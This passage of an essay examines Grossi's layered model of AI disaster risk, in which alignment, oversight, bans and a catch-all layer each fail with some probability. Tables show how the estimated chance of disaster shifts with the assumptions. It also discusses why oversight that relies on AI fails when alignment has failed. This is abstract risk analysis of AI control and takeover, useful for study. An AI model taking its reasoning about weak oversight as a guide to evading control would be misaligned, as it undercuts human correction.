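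Grossi shows how easily this figure changes. People may have to rely on AI to oversee AI, and that kind of oversight will fail if alignment has failed. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success depended on aligned AI, oversight would have only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. There may also be protections nobody has thought of, which Grossi represents with a catch-all layer.

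| Assumption | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Four layers, 50% each | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight depends on aligned AI | 9.4% |
| A third depends on aligned AI and a third on a ban | 10.4% |
| Four original layers and one catch-all, 50% each | 3.1% |
| The catch-all turns out to contain four layers | 0.39% |

The highest figure is almost 27 times the lowest, even though nobody in the example has learned anything about AI. Grossi concludes that we probably can't put a number or even a sensible range on the chance of disaster, only a figure conditional on what the unknown layers are like.

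The table is a good argument against probabilities that come from the principle of indifference, which Grossi acknowledges is controversial. Even the step from 6.25% to 9.4% depends on that principle. Someone could ask directly whether oversight without aligned AI would work, give that question 50%, and get 6.25% again. But this isn't a reason to give up on probabilities that rest on evidence, because the example treats a layer that people have studied for years the same as one that nobody has imagined.

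Grossi also objects that the layers affect each other, as do attempts to strengthen them. Evidence can't easily remove this objection. If governments try to ban research and fail, they may be left with outdated methods of controlling a powerful AI. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where fear after accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors. A forecast that makes people act can thus change the probability it was meant to estimate.

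A conditional probability can still be useful. Suppose that someone gave alignment and oversight a 50% chance of failing each, if the earlier layers failed, and that the events of July persuade her to raise both figures to 70%. The chance that both fail goes from 25% to 49%. How much this matters depends on whether she expects anyone to build extremely powerful AI:

| Chance that extremely powerful AI gets built | Chance of disaster before July | After July |
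|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 44.1% |

Her estimate nearly doubles in every row. She and a colleague may disagree about which row to use and whether 70% is too high, but they can now argue about how fast AI is improving and what the agents did, rather than how many futures each of them can imagine.
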